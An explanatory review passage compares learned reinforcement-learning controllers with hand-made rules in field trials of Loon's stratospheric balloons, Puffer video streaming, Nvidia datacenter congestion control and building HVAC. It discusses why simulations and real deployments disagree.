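Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can only go up or down, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. Loon's engineers had spent years refining a controller called StationSeeker, which combined hand-made rules with statistical estimates of the wind. Candido (2020), Loon's chief technology officer and one of those engineers, describes how a learned controller replaced it in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

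The learned controller trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with it and one with StationSeeker over Peru, and the learned controller's balloon stayed closer to its target throughout. Two balloons could differ by luck, so the team ran a longer test over the Pacific, at a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept its balloons within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power.

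StationSeeker treated being closer to the target as better, although the task only required the balloon to stay within 50 km. It tended to fly quickly towards the target, overshoot and have to turn back. The learned controller let the balloon drift anywhere inside the 50 km circle, which saved power for when the wind carried it out of range.

Loon then adopted the learned controller for normal operations, with a separate safety layer around it. Candido reports improvements on almost every measure, but Loon closed in 2021, so there is no long record of the controller in use.

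StationSeeker may also have been too low a standard. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that uses equations for the balloon's physics and needs no training. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time and a public version of Loon's learned controller did so 31.8% of the time, a difference of about 1.8 hours a day. The learned controller also ran the battery too low more often.

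The planner had an advantage because its equations were essentially those of the simulator, but it still won when most of the physics was replaced with constants. It lost its lead when it planned only 90 minutes ahead, or when it revised its plan only about every ten hours. It also lost its lead when wind forecast errors were about three times their usual size, because it treats its wind estimates as exact. Nobody has reported flying the two controllers side by side. Still, the result suggests that Loon's trial showed a weakness in one set of rules, not in human knowledge about balloons generally.

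### A simple rule for video

A streaming service cuts a video into pieces a few seconds long and stores each piece at several quality levels. A controller chooses the quality of the next piece. If the piece is too large for the connection, the video stalls. A simple rule, called buffer-based control, picks higher quality when the viewer's device holds more seconds of unplayed video.

Researchers had often used this rule as a baseline and beaten it. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) tested it on Puffer, a free television website they built for the purpose. The site randomly assigned each session to a method, and viewers didn't know which one. Over about seven months, the main experiment covered 458,801 streams with a total length of 8.5 years.

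| Method | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| Planner | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| Cautious planner | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

Pensieve, one of the controllers in which REGUARD later found weak spots, was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and had beaten the buffer rule in earlier tests. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than the buffer rule's, and its small advantage in stalling could be due to chance. On slow connections it stalled less, but its picture quality was still worse.

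The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Pensieve, because Pensieve maximised the amount of data per second while the other methods used a measure of picture quality. Yan and colleagues couldn't change this, but they asked Pensieve's creators how to set it up and trained six versions before choosing one.

Fugu, the researchers' own method, was the only one to beat the buffer rule on both stalling and picture quality. It leaves the decisions to a conventional planner and uses a neural network only to predict how long each piece will take to arrive. The researchers trained this predictor on data from Puffer's viewers. When they trained it on data from an emulated network instead, Fugu did far worse on the real site than every other method. The age of the data mattered much less. In August, a predictor trained in February did about as well as one retrained every day.

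Even this much video left a lot of uncertainty, because only 3% of streams stalled and a few bad connections could change a method's average. The researchers calculated that even with a year of video per method, they could not reliably detect a 20% reduction in stalling. Earlier studies had claimed gains of 10–15% after hours or days of testing.

### Congestion in data centres

When many computers in a data centre send data through the same switch, its queue fills and it drops packets. Each sender needs a rule for how fast to transmit. DCQCN, a widely used rule, slows the sender when switches mark packets to warn of congestion. Swift reacts to delay, and HPCC uses detailed measurements from the switches.

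*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues, 2021) tested these rules in Nvidia's simulator and found that each failed at least one test. DCQCN took too long to return to full speed after a short burst of other traffic. HPCC lost packets for long periods when 4,096 data streams shared one receiver, and so did Swift with 8,192. A learned controller trained with at most eight senders avoided heavy packet loss in all these tests, but with 8,192 streams its slowest stream got only 29% of the speed of its fastest.

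The experts' knowledge went into the reward, which is

−(target − delay ratio × √rate)²

The delay ratio is the current round-trip time divided by the round-trip time in an empty network, and the rate is a share of the line's capacity. All streams in the same queue have nearly the same delay ratio, so they can all meet the target only if their rates are equal. If the target is 0.5, 16 streams would each settle at 1/16 of the line's capacity, with a delay ratio of 2, because 2 × √(1/16) = 0.5.

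In its first test on real hardware, with 2,000 streams, the learned controller used 72% of the line's capacity, compared with 78% for DCQCN and 83% for Swift. It took about 400 microseconds to make a decision, while the rules took about one. The simulator had modeled much faster hardware.

In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022) solved this by training small decision trees to imitate the neural network. The trees are chains of if-then rules and take 0.9 microseconds. The table compares them with a simplified neural network that takes 17 microseconds. It shows the share of the line's capacity that carried useful data when 64 streams were sending to one receiver.

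| Controller | Simulator | Real network cards |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92% | 31% |
| Decision trees | 92% | 86% |

The simulator gave both controllers the same decision time of two microseconds, so it couldn't show the difference that mattered most.

The trees were the only method to pass all four kinds of test on a live cluster of 64 computers (a smaller one for the test of reaction to bursts). With 4,096 streams and one receiver, they lost 2.8 packets per stream, compared with 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN. They did worse with very small messages, where they slowed down unnecessarily. Nvidia's researchers ran the trial themselves and had to write their own version of Swift, which may have been weaker than the original.

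The learned controller also broke a long-standing rule of network design. Chiu and Jain had shown that senders reach equal shares if they raise their rates by a fixed amount and halve them during congestion. They argued that senders don't reach equal shares if they multiply their rates both to raise and to lower them, and most later designs followed them. The learned controller multiplies in both cases, but it takes the recent past into account. If the network was congested a moment ago and now has room, it raises the rate by 15%. If the network had room then too, it raises the rate by 5%. Its streams had similar rates in most of Fuhrer and colleagues' simulations, so the old rule probably holds only for controllers without memory.

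Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Nvidia was turning their algorithm into a product for some of the world's largest data centres. Nvidia's product documentation page *Congestion Control Infrastructure* now lists two built-in algorithms, DCQCN and an extension of it that also measures delay, and describes neither as learned. Customers can program their own algorithms, so some may be using a learned controller, but learned controllers haven't become the standard choice.

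### Recent trials in buildings

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learned controller trained on a simplified model of a building, then ran the real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The same controller had looked mediocre in simulation because it was compared with an ideal planner, a much higher standard than the building's rules. It used 29% more energy than the planner for equally good temperature control.

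*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) ran a learned controller and a planner in a home for a month. A thermostat sat between the controllers and the equipment, and sometimes the equipment did something other than what the controller had chosen. Unless the training data records these mismatches, the learner will attribute the result to an action that never happened. The study recommends leaving such cases out of the training data. That prevents the error, but if the mismatches occur mostly in certain conditions, such as very cold mornings, the learner will have little data from those conditions.

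*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for the valves that supply chilled water to a building's air-conditioning units. Engineers normally tune these valves once, when the building opens. The new system learns on a device in the building. Every five minutes, one part of it estimates whether the last action helped, by comparing the outcome with a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. This is close to the replay test, with a prediction in place of the second run. The part that evaluates actions uses no signals from the parts that forecast temperatures and choose actions, so it doesn't simply inherit their errors. It can still be wrong, for example if somebody opens a window.

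### Where simulation and the field disagree

Simulations overstated how well the learned controllers worked in streaming and in data centres. Pergantis and colleagues found the same problem with conventional controllers in buildings, where reported savings were much larger against simulated baselines than against measured ones. The main exception is the balloon controller, which outperformed StationSeeker both in simulation and in the air.

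Simulator errors don't always favour the learned controller. DCQCN, a hand-made rule, coped in Nvidia's simulator when every computer sent data to every other, but it kept losing packets in the same test on the live cluster. An engineer who relied on the simulator would have trusted DCQCN too much.

A simulator can run two methods under identical conditions, but as Yan and colleagues point out, the error from simulating the wrong conditions is hard to calculate. A field trial includes conditions that nobody thought of, but they never repeat exactly, so comparing methods takes far more data. In the emulator, about 15 hours of recorded connections were enough to rank the streaming methods clearly, while years of video from the real site were not enough to distinguish some of them.

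Field trials also can't confirm what the laboratory experiments found about very bad rules. Berthelot and colleagues damaged an expert controller on purpose and the learners crashed a simulated aircraft, but no building manager would allow a similar test. The rules in the field trials had already survived years of use, so the trials mostly show how much a learner can improve on a decent rule.

### What the trials can't isolate

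Nearly all of these trials compare one complete controller with another. Luo and colleagues changed the constraints, the sensor data and the software during their trial, and had no time to test any of these changes separately. Testing their 59 action constraints one after another, for three months each, would have taken almost 15 years.

A large website can test a rule more easily than a building can, because it can run several versions of its controller at once. When Yan and colleagues made Fugu's network predict a single arrival time instead of probabilities for a range of times, video stalled for three to nine times as long as usual. A building has only one plant, so its engineers could alternate days with and without a rule, as the cooling trial did with whole controllers. They could do this only for the few rules that matter most.

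People also step in when something goes wrong. In the cooling trials, the plant returned to Trane's rules if the learned controller broke a constraint by too much or produced no action, and either side could switch it off at any time. These safeguards protect the building, but the trial then measures the learned controller together with its supervisors and its fallback. If analysts leave out the hours after control returned to Trane's rules, they may omit the hardest conditions and make the learned controller look better than it is. If they include those hours, they credit it with decisions that Trane's rules made.

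The published record is probably also too favourable. Most of these reports come from the companies or research groups that built the learned controller, and a company has little reason to publish a trial it abandoned after a week. Puffer is valuable partly because its researchers publish the data every day, including results from methods that did badly.
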